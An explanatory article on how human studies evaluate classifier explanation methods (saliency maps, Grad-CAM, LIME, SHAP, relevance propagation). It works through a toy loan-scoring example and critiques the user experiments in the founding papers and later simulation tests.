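# How people judge explanations of classifiers: testing saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation on human understanding

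## What do saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation show?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input (a photograph, a paragraph, a table row, a heart trace) to a class, such as "cat" or "spam". Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule can consist of millions of numbers. A doctor or loan officer cannot learn why the model gave a particular answer by reading those numbers, so researchers have built methods that explain individual decisions after the model has made them.

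Feature attribution is among the most common kinds of explanation. It gives each part of a single input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a number for its contribution to the model's output. Software usually shows the numbers for an image as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map, and the numbers for a table as a bar chart.

These pictures are for people to read, so it seems natural to judge an explanation by whether it helps people understand the classifier better. This is hard to test, partly because the numbers mean different things for different methods, and an evaluator has to know what a chart means before checking whether someone read it correctly.

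A toy lender makes the problem concrete. Suppose the lender computes

score = 2 × income + 1 × years in job − 3 × missed payments

and grants the loan when the score is above zero. One applicant has an income of 1 (in some convenient unit), 4 years in her job and 1 missed payment, so she scores 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 and gets the loan. The population averages are 1, 2 and 2, which would give a score of −2. Nobody needs an explanation method for a model this simple, but that makes it a good test case: any confusion left over has to come from the explanation.

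### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

The plainest attribution comes from calculus: nudge one pixel and see how fast the class score moves. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

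$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes $w$ for every pixel. For the loan formula, the derivatives are the coefficients 2, 1 and −3, which are the same for every applicant.

A derivative describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly, not of deleting it. The published maps also lose the sign, because Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the derivative and, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Drawn that way, the loan chart would read 2, 1, 3. Missed payments would be brightest, but the chart wouldn't show that they lower the score.

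Pixel-level gradient maps have another weakness, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, illustrated with a photograph of a cat and a dog: the map for "cat" looks almost the same as the map for "dog". Their method works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. There the network holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each grid and averages it over the grid's $Z$ cells, which gives one importance weight per grid:

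$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the grids using these weights and sets everything negative to zero (the ReLU function):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG and AlexNet, the image networks of the time, the result is a coarse grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. The map can show where the cat is, but Selvaraju and colleagues conceded that it leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat. Because the ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class, the reader cannot tell whether a dark region is irrelevant or counts against it. Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, so it cannot be applied to the loan formula.

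### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) never looks inside the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treated it as a black box that returns a score for whatever one feeds it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Cut the input into pieces that a person can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
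2. Make many copies of the input with a random selection of pieces switched off (words removed, patches greyed out), and record the classifier's score for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded scores from which pieces were on. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

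$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of pieces switched on or off, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to the original $x$. The penalty $\Omega$ limits $g$ to a set number of pieces. In the example that opens the paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as contributing and "no fatigue" as evidence against.

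LIME aims for local fidelity, meaning that $g$ behaves like the classifier near this one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two cases where this fails. If the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful. And if a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced several sources of uncertainty in the fitting procedure. Since the copies are random, a second run on the same input may return different numbers.

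### SHAP

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let the features become known one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in the expected output when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to single predictions:

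$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a two-feature example to show why the averaging matters. The model multiplies its inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, and is evaluated at the point (1, 1), with unknown features set to zero. The first feature revealed adds 0 to the output and the second adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ½.

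Lundberg and Lee proved that once $v$ is fixed, no other additive attribution has three properties they wanted. The attributions plus a base value must sum exactly to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. This is a real result, but it says nothing about which $v$ to use, and "the output if only these features were known" turns out to be ambiguous. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, separated two readings:

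- The conditional reading averages over people who share the known values. A feature that the model never uses can then receive credit, merely because it correlates with one that the model does use.
- The interventional reading fills in the unknown features from the whole population, whatever the known values are. It avoids that oddity, but it feeds the model combinations that never occur, and the model's behaviour on those leaks into the explanation.

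KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the 2017 paper, is meant to estimate the conditional quantity, but because it assumes that features are independent, it in effect computes the interventional one. Kumar and colleagues considered neither quantity satisfactory, and also argued that Shapley values are a poor match for what people want from an explanation.

For a linear model with independent features all of this collapses into something simple:

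$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

Each feature's attribution is its weight times the feature's value minus its average. The loan applicant gets 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 for income, 1 × (4 − 2) = 2 for years in job and −3 × (1 − 2) = 3 for missed payments. Adding these to the base value of −2 gives her score of 3.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required the total to stay the same at every layer, rather like water running through a branching pipe:

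$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Under the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes it down to its inputs in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $k$. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the relevance passed back from each. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

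The loan formula has a single layer. Its features contribute 2, 4 and −3, which sum to the output of 3, so relevance propagation assigns each feature exactly its own contribution. For a linear model, relevance is therefore weight times input, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* introduces the method as a generalisation of that product to deep networks.

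Conservation alone doesn't determine the numbers. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that divides the output according to the absolute size of each term. For the loan, this gives about 0.67, 1.33 and 1.00. The total is still 3, but missed payments now appear to support the application. They dismissed such a rule as unrealistic for many classification problems and defined relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several algorithms could meet.

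The basic rule also fails when the denominator is near zero, so in practice people stabilise the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains classifiers of tissue images with red and blue heatmaps. It enlarges the denominator by 1 in the network's fully connected classification layer. The same change would shrink the loan applicant's relevances to 1.5, 3 and −2.25, which no longer add up to her score.

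### One applicant, three charts

| Method | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | What the numbers answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | −3 | How far would the score move for one more unit of this feature? |
| Basic relevance propagation | 2 | 4 | −3 | Which amounts add up to her score of 3? |
| SHAP, independent features | 0 | 2 | +3 | What took her from the average score of −2 to 3? |

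All three rows are correct, but the contribution of missed payments changes sign between them because the methods use different points of comparison. Lundberg and Lee noted that relevance propagation amounts to measuring from a reference in which every activation is zero. Compared with someone who has never missed a payment, this applicant loses 3 points for missing one. SHAP compares her with the population, which averages two missed payments, so having missed only one adds 3 points.

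Income shows the same effect less obviously. It has the second-largest weight in the formula, but SHAP gives it zero because this applicant earns the average. A reader could easily conclude that the lender ignores income. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found the reverse in a simulated chaotic system, where an "important" variable may simply be the one whose value lies furthest from the chosen baseline. The gradient and relevance rows differ for another reason. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the coefficient of a linear model as its global attribution, which holds for every input, and the coefficient times the input value as its local one.

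LIME could produce either of the lower rows, depending on what "switched off" means. If it means setting a feature to zero, a LIME fit that keeps all three features gives 2, 4, −3. If it means setting the feature to its average, the fit gives 0, 2, +3. The finished chart may not show which definition was used.

Sarpong and Commey extend this point to every additive attribution, which they say depends on five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from reference to input, how the input is perturbed, and which quantity a backward pass conserves. No method avoids these choices, so they ask authors to report them alongside the heatmap. The resulting disagreements are large. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same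 prediction. They say the question of which of two such explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

That seems right for the three rows above, but it doesn't make every possible chart valid. A chart that gave the applicant's income −7 would not answer any sensible question about this lender. The argument does mean that people shouldn't be graded against a single answer key. "Her missed payment counted against her" is a correct reading of the relevance chart but an incorrect reading of the SHAP chart, so a grader has to know which chart the person saw and what its reference was.

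### Fidelity, plausibility and understanding

The literature has often confused an explanation's fidelity with its plausibility. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness or correctness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a separate text generator trained on explanations that humans had written. The generator learns to produce reasons that sound right, but nothing ties those reasons to what the classifier did. On this view, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

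*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In the loan example, the +3 for missed payments is exactly faithful to the comparison SHAP makes, but most loan officers would presumably find −3 more plausible because they know that missing payments is bad.

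*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user. A chart can be faithful to the model and look convincing but still leave its reader with a false belief about the model, and checking the chart against the model won't reveal that belief.

### Scores computed without people

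Most papers on explanation methods nevertheless check the chart against the model, because this takes little effort. They use functional metrics, which are scores that need no human participants. Two main families of these metrics measure fidelity.

One family of tests removes what the explanation highlights. In the deletion test, software replaces pixels with some filler, starting with those ranked highest by attribution, and tracks the class score. The faster the score falls, the better the explanation is rated. The insertion test starts from pure filler and restores the most important pixels first. The results depend on the filler. For the loan applicant, each chart wins the test whose filler matches its own reference. When features are set to zero in the order of the relevance chart (years in job, income, missed payments), her score goes from 3 to −1, −3 and 0. In the order of the SHAP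 chart, which starts with missed payments, the score first rises to 6. When features are set to the population average instead, the SHAP order takes the score from 3 to 0 and then to −2, while the relevance order still leaves it at 1 after two deletions.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for linear models in general. Gradient × input and a few related methods get the best deletion scores when the filler is zeros, but the plain gradient does when the filler is random noise. They then ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a standard image network, and the ranking of the methods changed with the filler. The ranking was also unstable on a newer vision transformer. Insertion rankings looked steadier, but that was because 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the image was still so full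 of filler that it looked unlike anything in the network's training data. None of the existing fillers they tested both removed the information and kept the image natural. They propose a filler, optimised for each model, that improves on that trade-off.

The other family measures overlap with a region known to matter. The pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in a modified form, counts a hit when the brightest point of the heatmap falls on the labelled object, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses. Other versions compute how much of the highlighted area lies inside the region. Researchers must know the right region in advance to use any of these measures. Real data rarely provide it, so they often build synthetic data and plant the feature themselves. As Baer and colleagues point out, even a highly accurate model may not be using the planted feature, and then a faithful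 heatmap would score lower for highlighting what the model did use.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids that by building the models for its benchmark by hand as well. Its true attributions still depend on a reference point, because the benchmark computes them relative to a baseline, which is zero unless otherwise specified. By that standard, the correct attributions for the loan applicant are 2, 4 and −3, and a SHAP chart measured from the population average would count as wrong.

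So a fidelity score is informative only if we know its filler or reference, and the two families can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Only experiments on people can show whether higher scores go with better human understanding.

### Three levels of evaluation

The usual way to classify evaluations of explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts them by how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

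In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the explanation. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive. They also allowed studies in which experts do a shortened or partial version of the task.

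Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Baer and colleagues call the simplified task a proxy task because it stands in for the real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three such tasks. In a binary forced choice, people see a pair of explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how changes to the input would affect the output, for instance what would have to be different for the model to reach another decision.

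Functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants and includes the metrics from the previous section. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who confusingly use the word "proxy" for this level, thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model or measure in question. They also saw it as a stopgap when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. But Baer and colleagues describe a field that in practice relies on functional scores for most of its evaluation and runs comparatively few user studies.

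### What "qualitative" can mean, and why behaviour matters

Papers that do bring in human judgement often call their evaluation qualitative, and the word hides some large differences.

Researchers sometimes evaluate these methods by looking at examples. Ribeiro and colleagues inspected the patches that LIME highlighted for an image network's three top classes and found them quite natural. Looking at examples is reasonable, but the people doing it know what they hope to see. According to Picard and colleagues, researchers in the early years mostly tested attribution methods this way, with a fair amount of confirmation bias. In later "sanity checks", researchers scrambled the network's weights and drew the maps again. Some methods turned out to depend only on the input image, so their maps gave no information about the model, however well they outlined the object. Inspection by eye is badly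 suited to catching maps that look plausible but don't reflect the model.

Other papers use "qualitative" to refer to ratings. Participants rate how clear or trustworthy they found an explanation, or how well they think they understood it. "Subjective" would be the better word, since the results are numerical. Forced choice between two explanations also belongs in this category. Doshi-Velez and Kim described it as a basic test of face validity made quantitative, which is fair because it only records which explanation people prefer.

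The third use is familiar from social science. Researchers interview participants or ask them to write down what they think the model does, then sort the answers into categories, which is called coding. Of the three uses, only this one lets researchers find out what a reader took "+3" to mean. It is also slow, and it depends on how well people can put what they learned into words.

We need a behavioural test to find out what a person can do with the explanation, since none of these shows it. For example, a tester could ask someone who has studied the SHAP chart what would happen if the applicant had missed one more payment. The correct answer is that her score would drop from 3 to 0 and the lender would refuse her. A reader who took +3 to mean that missed payments raise the score would predict the opposite. The mistake would show up in the answer even if the reader had rated the chart as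 completely clear and the chart had a perfect fidelity score.

Behavioural tests can overstate understanding too. The same confused reader could add the bars to the base value, get 3, and correctly predict that the lender grants the loan, without learning how it weighs missed payments. This is called leakage, because the explanation reveals the model's answer without showing how the model reached it. People can also predict well from a wrong theory. When Baer and colleagues had 200 participants predict a simulated classifier's decisions, some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked an open question about what the classifier had used. The prediction task alone would have suggested that they understood it.

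## How were these methods first tested on people, and what did those tests miss?

The papers that introduced LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all reported experiments on people. Most of the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Depending on the experiment, they picked the better of two classifiers, deleted words, shared out prize money or named the objects in heatmaps. A person can do some of these tasks without understanding a classifier, so it matters what each experiment compared the explanations with.

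### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues started with a classifier that was accurate for bad reasons. It sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94.0% of the test posts right, partly by relying on headers and the names of frequent posters. The word "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They trained a second version after removing many of these clues by hand, and it got 88.6% right. But on 1,638 web pages from outside the newsgroups, the cleaned version got 69.0% right and the original 57.3%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on these pages.

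Participants with basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six posts, with at most six words per explanation. They chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by an algorithm that selects posts whose explanations cover many important words without repetition. Participants did well in all four versions, and best with LIME explanations of posts the algorithm chose.

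In a second experiment, workers repaired the bad classifier. Ten people each read LIME explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, once per person, and showed each of the ten new versions to five more people. One further round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose after less than 11 minutes of human work per classifier. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. When the algorithm selected the posts, roughly 200 words were removed on average, and at least half of the workers had picked 174 of them.

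Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, objected that neither experiment had significance tests or a condition without explanations. The missing condition is the more serious problem, since the LIME paper does plot standard errors for the choice between classifiers. The first experiment shows that LIME beat the greedy method, but not that either beat reading the posts and the predictions alone. The second does not show how well the same workers would have done with a plain list of the most common words in each class, from which most people would also strike out "Posting".

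Ribeiro and colleagues gave a partial answer by citing another group's earlier study, in which participants failed to notice the problems in the same newsgroup data even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. This suggests that raw data would not have been enough, but the earlier study used different participants and a different task.

Participants could also succeed in both experiments without fully understanding the explanations. Someone who sees "Posting" in an explanation can reject the classifier without knowing which way the word pushed the prediction or how strongly. The experiments show that LIME can usefully draw people's attention to suspicious words, but not that people can interpret its numbers.

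### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known test in the LIME paper asked people how a classifier worked. Ribeiro and colleagues used features from Inception, Google's image network, to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on just 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

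Twenty-seven people with training in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's highlighted patches and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and noted who had mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature.

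| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the second row, since at least 13 people must have started mentioning snow and at most two can have stopped. But everyone answered twice and there was no control group, so the effect of the explanations is mixed up with the effect of a second look. Twelve people had already thought of the snow without explanations, and being asked the same question again suggests that the first answer was incomplete. A control group that saw the same pictures twice without explanations would have separated the two effects.

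The fall in trust is harder to interpret. People were right to trust this classifier less, but the experiment didn't include a good classifier, and people might have lost trust in a good one too after seeing its patches.

Alqaraawi and colleagues doubted that the result would carry over from a two-class model with one obvious bias to a network with many classes. The bias was also unusually well suited to LIME's explanations, because snow occupies a patch of the picture and everyone has a word for it. LIME's patches would not have revealed a bias towards sepia tones. Naming the snow is also easier than predicting what the classifier will do with a new picture, which later researchers asked people to do with husky and wolf images.

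### SHAP and people's own division of credit

Lundberg and Lee told participants a short story about a simple model, asked them to divide the credit for its output, and checked which method's numbers came closest to the participants' answers. This reversed the usual test, because participants produced their own explanation and never saw a SHAP chart.

In the first story, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people explained the score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms. SHAP averages each symptom's effect over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. Fever raises the score by 5 when added first and lowers it by 3 when added second, so its attribution is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and cough gets the same.

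In the second story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group wins $1 for each of the best player's correct answers, or $5. Fifty-two people divided the money. The best player adds $5 if he arrives before the second-best and $1 if he arrives after, so SHAP gives him the average, $3. By the same reasoning, the second-best gets $2 and the third gets nothing.

Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers matched SHAP much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation that compares each input with a chosen reference input. Their chart shows only the most common answer in each group, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone gave that answer or it was only slightly more common than the others.

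The stories are also weak evidence that people think in Shapley values. In the first story, any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and adds up to 2 must give each symptom 1. In the second, paying each man in proportion to his correct answers would give about $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which is close to SHAP's division. Both stories also have an obvious starting point of zero, either no symptoms or no correct answers. Neither includes a population average like the one SHAP used for the loan applicant, which made the missed payment change sign.

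The larger problem is the premise, stated openly by Lundberg and Lee, that a good explanation should agree with those given by people who understand the model. Their test therefore measures plausibility. Even a perfect result would not show whether someone could correctly read a SHAP chart for an unfamiliar model.

### Grad-CAM: naming the object and rating the network

In the Grad-CAM paper's human tests, Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM maps rather than plain Grad-CAM. They made these maps by multiplying the coarse Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that modifies the gradients as they pass back through the network and produces crisp, detailed pictures.

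The first test used photographs containing two kinds of object. Forty-three workers saw a map for one of them and said which of the two it depicted. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. This was a clear improvement, but still only about 11 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Deconvolution, another older method, reached 53.33%, although Selvaraju and colleagues found guided backpropagation nicer to look at.

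This test measures whether the map for "dog" looks like a dog. If the dog were cut out of the photograph and pasted on a black background, almost everyone would name it correctly, whatever the network had used to classify the photograph. A map that is supposed to separate the classes needs a good score, but a good score is little evidence that the map shows what the network used.

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*. Participants who knew some machine learning saw an animal photograph with maps for the network's four highest-ranked classes, and picked the map for the true class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 43.9% of the time with plain Grad-CAM, the best of nine methods, and 23.7% with FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers. But in a separate survey on bird photographs,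 participants rated FullGrad's maps the most consistent, at 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM's the least, at 3.22. The surveys were small, with about 20 to 25 responses each, and used different pictures. Still, how well a method does with people seems to depend a great deal on what they are asked.

In the second Grad-CAM test, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so workers had only the maps to judge by. The order of the networks varied. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

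People therefore preferred the better network based on its maps. But the experiment included only one pair of networks. If VGG-16 happened to produce tidier maps, workers who rated tidiness would have looked like good judges of reliability. The test needed a second pair in which the worse network had the tidier maps. Most of the effect also appeared with guided backpropagation alone, a method that soon came under suspicion of barely reflecting what a network has learned.

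### Heatmaps judged by eye, and the sanity checks

Relevance propagation was introduced without any such experiment. Bach and colleagues wrote that a human expert could "intuitively" verify a classification from the heatmaps. They applied the method to photographs, handwritten digits and synthetic pictures of geometric shapes, but based their claim about the expert on their own inspection of the results. Relying on inspection was normal at the time. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues wrote that they knew of no user evaluation of saliency maps on networks of this complexity. They overlooked the Grad-CAM tests, but anyone reading the literature could easily have made the same mistake.

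Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) exposed a weakness of such inspection with the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains what it learned should change when random numbers replace those weights. In the loan example, replacing the coefficients 2, 1 and −3 with random ones would change all three charts. If a chart stayed the same, it could not have been explaining the lender's decisions.

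"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights in three ways: all at once, cumulatively from one layer to the next, and one layer at a time with the others left intact. A second test retrained the network on shuffled labels, which no longer matched the images. Both tests checked whether the maps changed, using similarity scores such as rank correlation so that the comparison didn't rely on visual judgement.

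*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that barely changed when the classifier's weights or training labels did. Such maps convince people, probably because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture. The outline of a cat looks like a sensible reason for the answer "cat", even when it comes from a filter that has no connection to the classifier.

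These are the same two methods that Selvaraju and colleagues had shown to their workers. Despite the finding, Guided Grad-CAM must still contain some information about the network, because workers identified the object more often with it than with guided backpropagation alone. Probably the coarse Grad-CAM part showed where the object was, and guided backpropagation added crisp outlines that came mostly from the photograph. The ratings of the two networks look like weaker evidence, because AlexNet and VGG-16 have different architectures and their maps might differ even before any training. Showing workers maps from untrained copies of both networks would have shown whether they were responding to what the networks had learned.

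*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation by showing that the result of the weight test depends on the data. An ordinary photograph often has one prominent object, and a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map must highlight a different object when the task changes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason on this basis to prefer one over the other. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore be usable on another, but this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable for ordinary photographs.

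Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image network, finds that the maps change a lot when the weights do, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. This inference is too strong, because passing the check shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is correct. For example, a loan chart that reverses the sign of every coefficient and reads −2, −1 and 3 changes whenever the lender's formula changes, so it passes the check even though it is wrong about every feature. Passing also doesn't show how a person will interpret the map.

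### Captions on pictures of cabs

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports one early experiment that compared people's reading of saliency maps with what the networks had used to classify images. The researchers ran it to make the case for TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept, such as stripes, instead of to single pixels.

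Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture. In others, a random word replaced the caption with a set probability, up to 100%. A network trained on these pictures could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. To find out which, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high whatever the training set, so the picture mattered much more than the caption. For cucumbers, whether the picture or the caption mattered more depended on the network.

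Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then judged the networks from saliency maps. Each worker judged one network, trained with either perfect or completely random captions, and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two map types. The map types were integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. In each task, workers looked at four pictures with their maps, rated on 10-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and then rated their own confidence.

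Overall, the maps conveyed the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the cab class, workers wrongly judged the caption more important when the network had trained on perfect captions, and wrongly saw no clear difference when it had trained on random ones. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence was not a useful sign of whether they were correct.

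Workers may have scored 52% without guessing. Whenever one map type conveyed the right answer, the other did not, which by itself would put the average near one half. Workers may have read both maps attentively and been misled by one. The task also required a judgement that is hard to make from a heatmap. A caption is a small area with sharp edges, while a cab is a large area with fainter marks, and readers aren't told whether to go by the brightest pixels or add up all the marked ones.

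This experiment has a great advantage over the tests in the founding papers because the researchers had evidence, independent of the maps, of what the networks used. But it was small, with only three classes, and did not test LIME, Grad-CAM or relevance propagation. It also does not show that TCAV would have helped people more. TCAV's scores did rank the picture above the caption for cabs, but no worker had to interpret those scores. Kim and colleagues compared them directly with the workers' ratings of the saliency maps.

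## Can people predict a classifier's output after studying its explanations?

The workers in the cab experiment had to rate how much a caption mattered to a network, which is hard to express on a 10-point scale. A more direct check is to have people predict what a classifier will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) defends this approach with the example of a linear classifier, which people consider easy to interpret because they can remember its rule and work out its answer for any input. If someone can do the same for a neural network after studying its explanations, they have probably learned part of its rule. The paper also cites psychological research which holds that the function of explanations is to help people learn patterns that apply to new cases.

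### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person studies a few of the toy lender's decisions with their explanations, then predicts its decision on a new applicant. Suppose the applicant has an income of 2, 1 year in her job and 2 missed payments. Her score is 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, so the correct prediction is that the lender refuses her.

Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output people have already seen, usually with an explanation. For example, if the applicant who scored 3 had only just started her job, she would lose 4 points and the lender would refuse her. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed having people find such a change themselves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead gave people the change and had them predict its effect, because this is easier to do at scale. Researchers still use both tests. *Not All Explanations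 Simulate Equally* (2026) defines them in the same way and applies counterfactual simulation to language models.

### How people can score well without understanding

The most obvious problem is leakage, which can affect any forward test where people see an explanation of the same input whose output they must predict. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME displays a predicted probability, so people can read the likely answer from it. The usual remedy is to explain one set of inputs and test people on another. Counterfactual tests are less prone to leakage because they explain the original input, whose output people already know.

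People can also do well by ignoring the classifier. If it is right 83% of the time, someone who recognises the true class of every input and always predicts that class will score 83%. Hase and Bansal therefore chose forward-test inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which lowers that score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the output, so always answering "same as before" would also score 50%. But because the classifier is wrong more often in the forward test than in normal use, the scores don't show how well people would predict its output in practice.

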